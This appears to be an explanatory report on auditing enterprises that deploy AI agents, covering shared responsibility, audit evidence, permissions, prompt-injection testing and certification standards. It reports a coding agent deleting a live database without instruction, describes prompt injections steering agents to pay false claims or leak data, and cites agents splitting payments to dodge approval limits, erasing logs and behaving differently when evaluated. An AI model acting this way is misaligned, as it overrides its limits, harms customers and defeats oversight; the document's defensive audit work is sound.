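# Auditing the security and safety of enterprises that deploy AI, and who should do it

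## What a deployer is, what an audit is, and who can carry one out

A deployer is an organisation that uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system in its own work or offers one to its customers, usually one built on a model that someone else trained. A bank with a customer-service chatbot is a deployer, and so is a hospital whose staff summarise patient notes with a language model. A developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the model and supplies it to others. An audit of a deployer uses evidence to assess, against stated criteria, how securely and safely the organisation runs the AI systems it has bought or built.

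Much of the work on AI audits concerns developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed scheme for outside audits of the firms that make the most capable models, and explicitly excludes companies that only deploy or integrate other people's systems. Most of the AI audit duties that legislators have written or proposed also target developers. A rule or finding about developers may not apply to a bank or hospital that deploys AI, so it is always worth checking whether it concerns developers or deployers.

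### Developer, vendor and deployer

Many deployers never deal with a developer directly. They buy from a software vendor that has built a product on the developer's model. The European Union's AI Act calls such a vendor a "downstream provider". Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, a federal regulator, describes this as a provider whose AI system integrates a model, whether its own or someone else's. The compliance guide Standard Intelligence summarizes the Act's definition of a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority for non-personal purposes.

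A company that deploys AI can also count as a provider or developer. The Austrian regulator RTR notes that the Act treats deployers as providers in certain cases. Under the definition that Brundage and colleagues use, a company that adds significant new features to a frontier model, such as the ability to use tools, is a developer. A bank that connects a model to its payment system may therefore be more than a deployer.

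An accident on 24 April 2026 involved four organisations. PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and kept its data with a cloud host called Railway. A chatbot only converses, but an AI agent takes actions through software tools, such as searching files, writing code, using login keys and calling outside services (Live Science, *'I violated every principle I was given'*). The agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it hit a mismatched credential. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, as reported in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, the agent then used an API token (a key that lets one program give orders to another) to delete a storage volume that nobody had told it to delete. The volume held the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS's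 customers lost reservations, and some could not find the records of people who had come to collect a car.

It is hard to blame the deletion on one party. Techzine reported in *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* that the token had a narrow purpose but broad permissions. Railway's API deleted data immediately, although its dashboard gave human users 48 hours to undo the same action. Cursor built the agent, Anthropic trained the model inside it, and PocketOS ran the agent where it could access a live key. Most of this account comes from Crane, who had reason to spread the blame, but Railway has confirmed that its API lacked the undo window. Railway has since recovered the data and made API deletions reversible for 48 hours too.

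The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) from CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, aims to give every component of an AI system exactly one accountable owner. Its worked example is a customer chatbot that leaks personal data after a prompt injection, an attack that plants hostile instructions in material the system reads.

- The developer answers for the model's susceptibility to such instructions and for documenting its known weaknesses.
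- The cloud platform answers for walling off one customer's systems from another's.
- The builder of the application, often a vendor, answers for input checks and for the access limits that should have kept the chatbot away from personal data.
- The deployer answers for classifying the data, for deciding what the chatbot could reach, and for having a plan when something goes wrong.

The developer controls training and the safeguards inside the model, the deployer controls data, permissions, tools, users and monitoring, and the vendor sits between them. The deployer's share of responsibility depends on what it buys. A customer of a finished product such as Microsoft Copilot still sets usage policy, classifies its data and configures the business rules, while an organisation that runs a model on rented servers is responsible for nearly everything. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility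 model* divides responsibility more simply, into platform, application and usage. Microsoft says the customer must always set up its own oversight and manage identity and access. Microsoft sells the platform, so it benefits from assigning these duties to the customer. However, *The Shared Responsibility Model for Responsible AI*, from ISACA, a professional association of IT auditors, gives similar duties to companies that build a model into a service for their own customers. These companies are responsible for managing user access, filtering content, monitoring use and keeping audit logs.

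CoSAI wanted to replace shared accountability with a single owner, but it departs from that principle for the most independent agents. Where a person starts each action, it holds the user or the user's organisation accountable. Where the agent works within guardrails under supervision, the application's builder is accountable. For agents that run with little or no supervision, the builder shares accountability with the supplier of the agent platform, and the deployer still answers for the agent's boundaries, the escalation rules and the means to intervene.

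### Why a safe model does not make a safe deployment

Whether an action does harm often depends on facts that the model has no access to, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024). They point out that a phishing email is an ordinary email with a link in it. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never receives, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse ordinary emails too. Similarly, the same command to delete a storage volume is routine in a test environment but ruinous in a live one.

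Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse, and they say their argument is weaker for accidents and prompt injection. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, holds that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or its setting. Even this moderate view matters for deployers, because better training might make a model less likely to delete something rashly, but the model can't delete anything through an access token that lacks delete permission.

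Safety engineers have long worked this way. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call work on the general model "upstream" and work on a system where it is used "downstream". Their example is a humanoid robot used in a care home or a factory. In the care home it moves among frail people, so the engineers limit its force. In the factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, who need to switch off its autonomy before they start work. McDermid and colleagues doubt that even a simple component is easy to assess without knowing how it will be used. An electric car motor might sit on each wheel or on one axle, and analysing every possible arrangement is harder than analysing the actual one, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

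Conversely, Brundage and colleagues hold that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model. A bank can show an auditor its permissions and logs but not how the developer trained the model, so for that the auditor must rely on the developer's word or on somebody else's audit.

### Security and safety

Cybersecurity protects systems and data from attackers, while safety means preventing harm from the system's own errors and unauthorised actions. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two by intent, using the example of a message sent over a noisy channel. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals accidental corruption but not deliberate tampering, because an attacker can compute a new checksum to match the altered message. Detecting tampering requires a code that depends on a secret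 key, even though the damage to the message may be identical. A self-driving car can likewise be safe in normal traffic but vulnerable to hackers, and a medical system can be secure against intruders but still harm patients through bias. Usage varies, and the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use under safety.

Security and safety overlap in AI agents. Lin and colleagues describe how a breach can cause a safety failure, and how a safety flaw, such as a model that trusts its input too readily, can let an attacker in. No attacker was involved when PocketOS's agent deleted the volume, but a support ticket with a hidden instruction to delete it could have led to the same result. A token without delete rights would have prevented the deletion in either case, while a filter that screens incoming text for hostile instructions would have helped only against the ticket.

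A security auditor might well have flagged the PocketOS token because someone could steal it, without asking what the agent does when a credential fails. Security and safety auditors both look for controls, meaning specific safeguards they can check, such as a limit on what an agent may access. Rules written into an agent's prompt are only requests to the model, and Techzine's reading of the accident is that they do not work as enforceable controls.

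### What counts as an audit

The International Organization for Standardization's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) describe an audit as an independent and methodical process in which the auditor gathers verifiable evidence and judges how far it meets a set of criteria. Every audit has a scope, which is the sites, units, activities and period it covers. For AI, the scope also includes the systems and risks covered. The auditor has not checked anything outside the scope, so a clean report on a company's data centre is no evidence about its coding agents.

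Several neighbouring words often stand in for "audit" and mean something else.

| Term | What it is | Example at a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A measurement or analysis of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it | Testers count how often a chatbot reveals account data |
| Attestation | An auditor's signed opinion on an organisation's statement about its own controls | A SOC 2 report on a software vendor |
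| Certification | A certificate that an organisation or product meets a published standard | A certificate for information security management |
| Accreditation | Formal recognition that an auditor or certifier is competent and independent | A national body vets the firm that issued the certificate |
| Supervisory examination | An inspection by a regulator's own staff, who can demand records and order corrections | Bank examiners review how a lender uses AI |

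Standards bodies use "attestation" more broadly than accountants do. In the ISO vocabulary, which Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces, it means any statement that set requirements have been shown to be met, including a company's declaration about itself. In that vocabulary, certification is third-party attestation, as IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) explains. The vocabulary adds that such a statement is not in itself a legal guarantee.

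Audits also differ by who performs them. In a first-party, or internal, audit, the organisation checks itself. ISO also counts an audit done on the organisation's behalf as internal, so a consultant who runs one for a deployer is doing first-party work. In a second-party audit, a customer or another party with an interest in the organisation checks it, as when a hospital audits the vendor of its note-taking software. In a third-party audit, an independent outsider checks it. ISO classes both regulators and commercial certifiers as third parties, although a certifier has no power to order corrections.

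An audit gives outsiders assurance, meaning justified confidence in something they did not check themselves. Accountants distinguish between limited and reasonable assurance. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, mainly asking questions and analysing figures, and reports that nothing came to light to suggest that the statement under review is materially wrong. Reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, requires enough testing for the auditor to conclude that the statement is right in all material respects.

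For developers, Brundage and colleagues propose a finer scale of four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on information the company supplies, and at the highest the auditor can rule out material deception. They place the best current practice at level 1 and consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. The scale grades audits by how much the auditor took on the company's word, and that criterion suits audits of deployers just as well.

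### What "adequate" can mean

Someone who calls a deployer's protection adequate may mean that the deployer obeys the law, meets a published standard, or has reduced risk to an accepted level. ISO reserves the word "compliance" for obeying the law, and the word for meeting a standard is "conformity". The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page.

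A deployer can achieve one of the three without the others. It can comply with every rule and still run a large risk that no law covers, and it can hold a certificate whose scope excludes its agents. Reduced risk is closest to what patients or account holders care about, but it is the hardest to show. Safety engineers try to show it with what McDermid and colleagues call a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined setting. Someone must still decide what is acceptable, and the deployer is poorly placed to do so when others bear part of the loss, as the car rental firms did in the PocketOS case. According to McDermid and colleagues, scrutiny in traditional safety engineering is generally more independent when the potential for harm is greater.

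### Who should check

People disagreed about AI audits before today's agents existed. NTIA, a US government agency, asked for comments on AI accountability in general, and its *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) records a wide split. The trade union federation AFL-CIO wanted mandatory audits, while OpenAI and the US Chamber of Commerce favoured voluntary commitments. Three advocacy groups, Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, warned that schemes built mainly on audits, especially internal ones, tend to strengthen the largest firms and hamper regulators. NTIA supported a mix of internal and independent checks and thought the riskiest systems might need independent ones.

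There are three positions on who should audit deployers. Supporters of government inspection want public examiners to do it, because examiners can demand records and order corrections. Supporters of industry self-governance would leave it to deployers, their customers and their suppliers, who know the systems and stand to lose money if they fail. Supporters of licensed private auditors want independent firms to do it, with the government licensing the firms and revoking the licences of those that audit badly.

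These camps disagree partly about values, but also about three questions of fact: whether enterprises already protect their AI deployments adequately, whether outside audits work, and who has the skills and access to carry them out.

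## What an audit of an enterprise's AI deployment would examine

Suppose a home insurer uses an AI agent to settle small claims. The agent reads customers' mail, looks up their policies and pays valid claims of up to £500. It passes anything larger to a human claims handler. A software vendor built the agent on a developer's frontier model and sold it to the insurer, which connected the agent to its mailbox, policy database and payment system.

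An auditor would need criteria for assessing the insurer. The most detailed criteria for agents are in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies involved, announced it on 1 May. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) added interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. A month earlier, a government-backed assessment had identified 19 instances, across 10 evaluation runs, of agents taking actions that involved real people or organisations, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*.

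Neither text binds the insurer, and the NCSC intends to replace its interim advice with formal guidance. The parts of the joint guidance on design and development are mostly for whoever builds the agent, which here is the vendor. The parts on deployment and operation are for both vendors and operators, so an auditor of the insurer would take most criteria from those and turn the rest of the guidance into questions for the vendor.

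The auditor can draw on five kinds of evidence. Interviews show what staff believe happens, and documents record what managers decided should happen. Configuration settings show what the system allows at the moment the auditor checks them. Logs show what the system did over a period, if they are complete. In a live test, the auditor makes the system do something and watches. These sources can easily conflict. At an insurer, for example, the head of claims may say that the agent can't pay more than £500, and the written policy may set the same limit, while the actual setting is £5,000 because an engineer raised it to clear a backlog. An audit based only on interviews and documents would miss the higher limit and pass the insurer.

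### Fixing the scope

The audit's scope should cover each claim from the arrival of the letter to the money leaving the account, although the insurer might offer a narrower scope, such as the vendor's software alone. A payment also depends on the mailbox, the database, the payment system, the people who approve larger claims and a scanning tool that turns photographed invoices into text. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that security risks in agents often come from interactions between components, so analysing the components one by one is not enough. The scope should also state the period and the risks covered, which should include wrongly refused claims as well as theft.

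The main evidence is a scope statement and a diagram of the system. The auditor can check the diagram by asking engineers to walk through a real claim and by listing the connections in the configuration. The scope fails if it leaves out something that can change a payment and nobody can explain why. Likely omissions include the scanning tool and a test environment from which an agent can reach a key to live systems, as an agent did at PocketOS.

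The joint guidance says that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A £500 payment may be low-risk for an insurer, but customers' letters about a burglary or a house fire contain sensitive details, so on a strict reading the claims agent fails before any testing starts. It would be more useful for the auditor to record the departure from the guidance and ask for the document in which a named manager accepted the risk. The NCSC's August advice also begins with a decision about how much autonomy the agent needs, as Heaton (2026) explains in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*. Heaton is a consultant who sells reviews of this kind, but he is right that the more freely an agent acts, the stronger the other controls need to be. An insurer with no record of its decision about autonomy cannot show that its controls are strong enough, which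 is a failure in itself.

Other criteria could come from ISO standards or from AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. An auditor at a US bank would also look at the examination framework of the OCC, a federal bank regulator.

### Listing every AI system

If a tool is missing from the insurer's list of AI systems, no later check will cover it. The insurer probably has a register that lists the claims agent with its owner and purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations keep a trusted registry of agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent or cryptographic key that is not on it. An auditor can repeat the comparison by exporting all accounts and keys from the insurer's identity system, pulling the network logs of traffic to AI services, and looking for anything that is not in the register.

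Tools that staff use without approval are harder to find. A claims handler who is behind on letters may paste a letter into a chatbot on a personal account. Office network logs will show some of this use, but not use on a phone with a mobile connection, and expense claims may show subscriptions. Interviews matter more here than at most other steps, and they work better if staff can answer without fear of punishment. The auditor should also ask about software that the insurer has owned for years, since an update may have added AI features that never went through purchasing.

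Some agents add to the list themselves by creating sub-agents to handle parts of a task, and the operator can't always see this happening. The register should state whether the claims agent can create sub-agents, and the logs should be consistent with that entry.

A running system that is missing from the register is a failure if it can reach customers' data or money. An unregistered chatbot that answers questions about the canteen is less serious, although the auditor might still ask how the enterprise missed it.

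### Identities and permissions

The claims agent should have its own account. If it uses an engineer's login, the insurer cannot tell which of them made a payment or block one without blocking the other. Heaton reports that the NCSC wants each agent to have a distinct identity, permissions limited to its task, and preferably credentials that expire quickly. The auditor can verify most of this by exporting the agent's permissions and the expiry date of every key it holds.

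In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance that resembles the insurer's situation, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's permissions, and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action came from a trusted account. At the insurer, the minor tool could be the invoice scanner, so the auditor needs to check what the scanner can reach. The auditor should also check whether the payment system verifies the agent's authority for each payment. In another scenario, an attacker reaches billing and refunds because the system relies on a decision it stored at start-up.

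A live test can settle some of these questions quickly. The auditor uses the agent's account in a copy of the system to try to pay £501 and then to raise the agent's limit. Both attempts should fail regardless of the agent's written instructions.

Network access is a permission too. The NCSC's August advice describes four levels, which Heaton lists:

- Level 1: the agent can reach the whole internet.
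- Level 2: it can reach only destinations on an approved list.
- Level 3: it can reach only the AI model's own service.
- Level 4: it has no external access, and the model runs inside the agent's sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the agent can touch.

The claims agent needs level 2 if it uses an outside payment service. Level 1 would be a failure even if the agent could not pay anyone. Heaton points out that an agent that can see private information, read outside content and make outbound connections can leak the information, because instructions hidden in the content can make the agent send it out in an ordinary web request. Read-only access does not prevent this, but limiting the agent to an approved list of destinations can.

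An auditor often cannot check every permission by hand. Suppose the insurer's agents and automated accounts hold 2,000 permissions. A program can list them in seconds, but it takes someone who understands claims work to judge whether an agent needs each one, so the auditor checks a random sample. If a share *p* of the permissions is wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* contains no wrong ones is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A sample of 25 would therefore miss every wrong permission about 60% of the time if 2% are wrong (0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.60), and about 7% of the time if 10% are wrong.

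| Permissions sampled | Chance of finding an error if 2% are wrong | If 5% are wrong | If 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40% | 72% | 93% |
| 60 | 70% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 150 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A clean sample of 25 permissions is good evidence that errors are not widespread, but it can easily miss a low error rate. If 40 of 2,000 permissions (2%) are wrong, a sample of 25 will more likely than not include none of them. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor needs to sample about 150.

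Random sampling also gives every permission equal weight, although an unneeded permission to change a customer's bank details could do more damage than the other 39 errors together. A sensible auditor would check every permission that concerns payments, bank details, logs or the agent's own access, and sample the rest. Any unneeded permission in the first group is a failure, while a single error in the second is a reason to draw a larger sample.

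### Data, suppliers and model versions

Each time the agent handles a claim, it may send a customer's letter to the vendor's servers and on to the company that runs the model. The auditor compares the insurer's diagram of where data goes, the contracts that govern where it may go, and the network logs. The auditor can also run a live test by submitting a claim for a fictitious customer with a distinctive name, then searching for that name in every system that the insurer and its suppliers can search. If the data has reached a company that no contract covers, or a supplier has kept it longer than agreed, the insurer has failed this step.

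A supplier's own assurances are weaker evidence. FIOR, for example, sells a gateway that checks AI agents' actions before they run. NCC Group, a security firm, recently evaluated 72 claims about the product and graded each as met, unmet, in doubt or resting on an assumption. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* reports that none was unmet and that the only one in doubt concerned accessibility for people with disabilities. But this type of assessment tests whether a product can protect itself, not whether every advertised security function works, and the results apply only to version 26.2. FIOR also says that no information leaves the customer's organisation, but NCC Group documented outbound connections to a system that FIOR hosts and did not specify what they carry. An insurer that bought the gateway because of the assessment would still need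 someone to examine those connections.

Heaton turns the NCSC's advice into questions that buyers of agents can ask the supplier. At which of the four network levels does the agent run? Whose identity does it use, and can it have its own? What does the supplier log, and can the customer see the logs? How does the customer turn the agent off? An auditor would look for the answers in the contract and then check them against the configuration. The contract should also require the supplier to report incidents and to give notice before it changes the model. Without that notice, the insurer might learn of a change only after its customers began to receive odd letters.

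The insurer should be able to say which versions of the model, the vendor's software and the written instructions handled any given claim. The auditor picks a few claims from different months and asks for the versions behind each. If the insurer can't answer, it can't connect a run of bad decisions to the change that caused them. The joint guidance also recommends a way to return to an earlier version known to behave well, and the auditor can ask the insurer to demonstrate this in a test environment.

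### Resistance to hostile input

Anyone can write to the claims agent, so anyone can put a prompt injection in a letter or attached invoice to try to make the agent pay a false claim or disclose another customer's details. The auditor's specialists test for this by sending such mail to a copy of the system that has the same settings as the real one but no real money or customers, and counting how often the agent does something it should not.

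If an auditor makes 300 attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 1%. At a rate of exactly 1%, the chance of 300 failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so at the usual 95% confidence level the auditor can rule out rates above 1% but not lower ones. The upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of attempts, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts with no successes. A 1% rate would not reassure an insurer that accepts mail from the public, because an attacker who sent 70 letters would have about an even chance of at least one success.

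Even this limit assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the attacks the insurer will face. Real attackers break both assumptions. They learn from each refusal and change the next attempt, so their chance of success rises. Once an attack works, they reuse it, and the next hundred attempts may all succeed. They also choose the most promising method rather than a random one from the tester's collection.

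The tester's trials may not be independent either. Suppose the 300 letters are ten basic attacks, each worded thirty ways, and all the wordings of one attack succeed or fail together. The test then contains about as much information as ten trials, and the upper limit is 26% instead of 1%.

In their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that current evaluation methods can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions, which can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". They add that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. Testers can reduce this problem by making their letters look like ordinary mail and by comparing the agent's behaviour in the test with its logs from live work.

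Testing is still useful because one successful attack proves that a system has a weakness, though even 300 failed attacks don't prove that it has none. Testers who know how the system works and have time to adapt their attacks will learn more than they would from a fixed list, and their report should state how much time and knowledge they had.

The auditor should also assume that some attack will eventually succeed and examine what would happen next. Heaton quotes the NCSC's warning that a model's internal safeguards "can be bypassed" and reports that the NCSC considers them insufficient on their own in higher-risk settings. So the testers might act as the agent, issue the worst commands its account allows, and see what the payment system accepts. If the system pays only into bank accounts that the insurer has already verified, with a daily ceiling on the total, a successful injection costs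 a known and limited sum. If it pays any account the agent names, that is a serious failure, even if none of the 300 hostile letters succeeded.

### Human approval

Some agents only suggest actions, some need a person to approve each step, and some act alone. The claims agent acts alone up to £500 and needs approval above that. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. They also want a person to approve in advance any action where an error would be costly or hard to reverse. A bank transfer to a stranger is hard to reverse, so the auditor should ask how the insurer chose the £500 limit and expect to see a written risk assessment.

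An auditor can easily read the approval setting from the configuration, but finding out whether handlers actually review the claims they approve takes more work. If two handlers approve 400 referred claims in a seven-hour day, they have about two minutes for each. The log will contain the actual times, and a long run of approvals at five seconds each suggests that people are clicking without reading. Interviews may explain why. Handlers may have learned that the agent is nearly always right, or their targets may leave no time for reading. With management's consent, the auditor can also put twenty claims with obvious errors into the live queue and count how many the handlers stop. If they approve most of them, the insurer has no working approval step, even if its policy requires one.

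An agent may also avoid the threshold without an attacker's help. The joint guidance describes agents that take shortcuts that technically meet a goal but defeat its purpose, such as an agent that must maximise uptime and disables security updates because they require a reboot. A claims agent meant to close cases quickly might settle a £900 claim as two payments of £450. The auditor can search the payment log for several payments to one customer within a few days.

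### Logs, shutdown and incident response

To test the logs, the auditor picks some payments at random and asks the insurer to reconstruct each one, from the letter to the bank transfer. The insurer should be able to show what the agent read, which version of the model it used, which tools it called and who approved the payment, if approval was required. Running the claim through the agent again cannot replace these records, because the same input can lead to different actions. The agent's own explanation is not enough either. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using several independent monitoring systems to check an agent's reports against the system logs.

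The agencies admit that good logging is difficult. Agents produce long chains of reasoning and a lot of repetitive data, and when several agents share a decision, it can be hard to tell which one caused an error. It is reasonable to compress logs to reduce storage costs, but it is still a failure if nobody can explain a payment.

The agent must not be able to alter its logs. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. The auditor can check for this by reviewing the configuration and then using the agent's account to try to delete a log entry in a test environment.

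Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports the NCSC's advice that an organisation should always be able to halt an agent immediately. A drill is the best evidence that it can. At an insurer, the auditor arrives on a Sunday evening, asks whoever is on duty to stop the claims agent, and times how long it takes. The agent has stopped only when its keys no longer work and the payment system is holding any queued payments. If the agent makes a payment every 30 seconds, a ten-minute delay allows 20 more payments, worth up to £10,000. In the same article, Harshil Parikh of the software security company Checkmarx says that someone has to be able to stop an agent without holding a meeting first. The insurer fails if only the vendor can stop the agent, and only during office hours.

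Stopping the agent is only the start of a response. The joint guidance asks organisations to develop and test procedures to detect, contain and recover from the compromise of an agent. The auditor can rehearse this with the insurer's staff, using a scenario in which a customer calls to say that she has received another customer's claim letter. Staff then need to find out who else received the wrong letter, contact the vendor, tell the people affected and decide whether the agent can keep running. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the organisation should settle who owns the agent, who monitors it and who can stop it before deployment. A common weakness to look for is a response plan that covers stolen laptops and ransomware but not the agent.

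An agent needs supervision while it is working, even if the enterprise has good records and a plan. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said after the recent incidents that relying on detection after the fact would not be enough, and called for real-time oversight. The insurer could, for example, set an alert that pauses payments when the hourly total is far above normal. The auditor can trigger the alert in the test copy and see whether anyone responds.

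### Re-testing after changes

A test result applies only to the system as it was when tested. A new model version, a change to the agent's instructions, an extra tool or a higher payment limit could each make the result invalid. Such changes also affect how often an auditor needs to return. The auditor compares the insurer's record of changes with its test reports and looks for changes with no later test. If the vendor switched models in March and the latest test is from January, the insurer is relying on a test of the old model.

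The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations extend an agent's access and autonomy in stages, and use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce them. The insurer might have started with an agent that only drafted decisions, then let it pay up to £100 and later up to £500. For each increase, the insurer should have supporting test results that predate the change. If the only recorded reason for an increase is a backlog of claims, the insurer raised the limit without evidence that the agent could handle it.

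### Errors that harm customers

The claims agent could resist every attack and still treat customers badly. It might refuse a valid claim, pay too little, or invent a policy exclusion. The joint guidance is of limited help here because it was written for cyber security. It does note that language models often produce plausible answers when they lack the knowledge, and that even an agent with access to documents may rely on its model's training data without making this clear. It recommends that agents give references for the key parts of their answers. An auditor can therefore check whether each refusal letter cites a clause, and whether that clause exists and supports the refusal.

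In the central test, experienced handlers decide a random sample of claims again without seeing the agent's decisions. The sample must include refused claims and claims that customers abandoned, since people who received their money are the least likely to have been harmed. Complaint records help, but many customers will not contest the refusal of a £200 claim.

The arithmetic from the hostile-input test applies here. If the agent decides 50,000 claims a year and the handlers find no errors in a sample of 100, the true error rate could still be about 3%, which would affect 1,500 customers a year. Error rates for smaller groups are harder to estimate. If one customer in twenty writes in a language other than English, the sample will contain about five of their claims. Even if all five decisions are correct, the error rate for that group could still be 45%. The auditor would need a separate,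 larger sample of their claims.

The insurer should decide what error rate it will accept before it sees the results. One reasonable benchmark is the rate at which its human handlers make similar mistakes, though few people will know that rate unless someone has measured it. The insurer fails if the error rate exceeds the limit or if it has set no limit. The auditor should also follow several wrong decisions to the end to see whether the customer could reach a person with the power to correct them. An occasional mistake may be tolerable if the insurer fixes it within a week, but much less so if the customer's appeal goes back to the same AI agent.

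### Singapore's trial of outside testing

Singapore has tried the technical part of such an audit with real deployers. In February 2025 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government body, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with specialist testing firms. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the pilot aimed to help codify good practice in testing such applications. The foundation explains that the testers examined the applications in real use, not the underlying models. In the insurer's case, they would have tested the claims agent, with its database and instructions, rather than the frontier model inside it.

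IMDA reports that 16 testers worked with 17 deployers. TechNode Global reports that the deployers came from ten industries, including finance and healthcare. The organisers published their findings and case studies on 29 May 2025, less than four months after the launch month ended. They counted more than 100 participants from nine geographies. These figures measure participation, not how many of the applications were safe or whether the tests prevented harm.

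According to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, IMDA and the foundation concluded that testing still depends on human experts throughout, both to design suitable tests and to interpret the results. This directly affects the cost of an audit. At the insurer, a program could send thousands of test claims to the agent overnight, but someone who knows insurance would still have to decide which claims to send and whether a refusal was right.

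The pilot also contributed to a set of voluntary guidelines, the Starter Kit. At the time of the pilot's report, it covered four risks, which the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* lists as hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial attack. These risks match the tests of hostile input and customer harm fairly well, but an auditor who used only this kit would not learn whether the insurer could stop its agent on a Sunday or whether a former employee's key still worked.

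The organisers have since made the arrangement permanent. The *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, describes a successor that opened on 7 July 2025 and still matches builders and deployers with outside testers. The successor also aims to help a market for AI assurance grow.

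## Existing standards and certificates for security and AI management

Before an auditor tests the claims agent, the insurer will probably hand over some certificates, a few of its own and more from the vendor. An auditor who trusts a certificate need not repeat the checks behind it. How much work this saves depends on what the certifier examined, at which organisation and over what period. Most certificates cover an organisation's general IT or its management. Among the main ones, only AIUC-1 requires tests of how an AI agent behaves.

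### ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2

ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security. An organisation that wants the certificate first decides which parts of its business to include. It then assesses the risks to information in those parts, chooses controls to reduce them, and sets up a "management system" with named owners, internal audits and regular reviews by senior managers. The 2022 edition has a reference list of 93 controls on matters such as access rights, suppliers, logging and backups. The organisation may leave some out, but it must justify each omission in a "statement of applicability".

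An accredited certification body audits an organization against the AI standard ISO/IEC 42001 in two stages. In stage 1, the auditor reviews the documents and design of the management system, and in stage 2, the auditor examines whether it works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes this process and compares it to the one for ISO/IEC 27001.

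An ISO/IEC 27001 auditor would look at how the insurer grants and withdraws access, and the claims agent's account should follow the same rules as any other. But the auditor checks only a sample of accounts, which may not include the agent's. Neither the standard's list of controls nor the UK's simpler Cyber Essentials scheme covers prompt injection.

The AICPA, the professional body for certified public accountants (CPAs) in the US, writes the SOC 2 criteria, and licensed independent CPAs use them to assess an organisation's controls over its information systems (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* page presents SOC 2 reports as a way to assess the risks of outsourcing, so a report usually concerns a supplier. The insurer would ask its vendor for one. The vendor's managers describe their system and state that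 its controls meet the criteria, and the CPA tests their claims and signs an opinion. Every report covers security, and it can also cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

A Type I report covers whether the controls were well designed on one date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Suppose the vendor has a rule that engineers lose their access on the day they leave. For Type I, the auditor reads the rule and checks that the vendor has a way to enforce it. For Type II, the auditor picks several engineers who left during the period and looks up when each account closed. If two accounts stayed open for a month, the auditor lists this as an exception in the report, but the overall opinion may still be favourable, so a buyer who reads only the opinion will miss the exception.

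A SOC 2 report normally lists controls that the supplier expects its customers to run, such as removing the accounts of former staff. The auditor does not check whether customers do so. The report may also exclude companies the supplier depends on, including the cloud host and the developer of the model. The insurer could therefore hold a clean report on its supplier that covers neither the frontier model nor the insurer's own settings.

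The AICPA proposed new SOC 2 criteria in October 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). It has also published ethics guidance for accounting firms that have business arrangements with the makers of software that helps companies collect evidence for SOC 2 audits. An accounting firm that gets clients through a software maker has a reason to keep those clients' audits quick and easy.

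### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the management-system approach to AI. The organisation adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses how its AI systems could affect people, and manages data and suppliers throughout each system's life. Developers, vendors and deployers can all seek certification.

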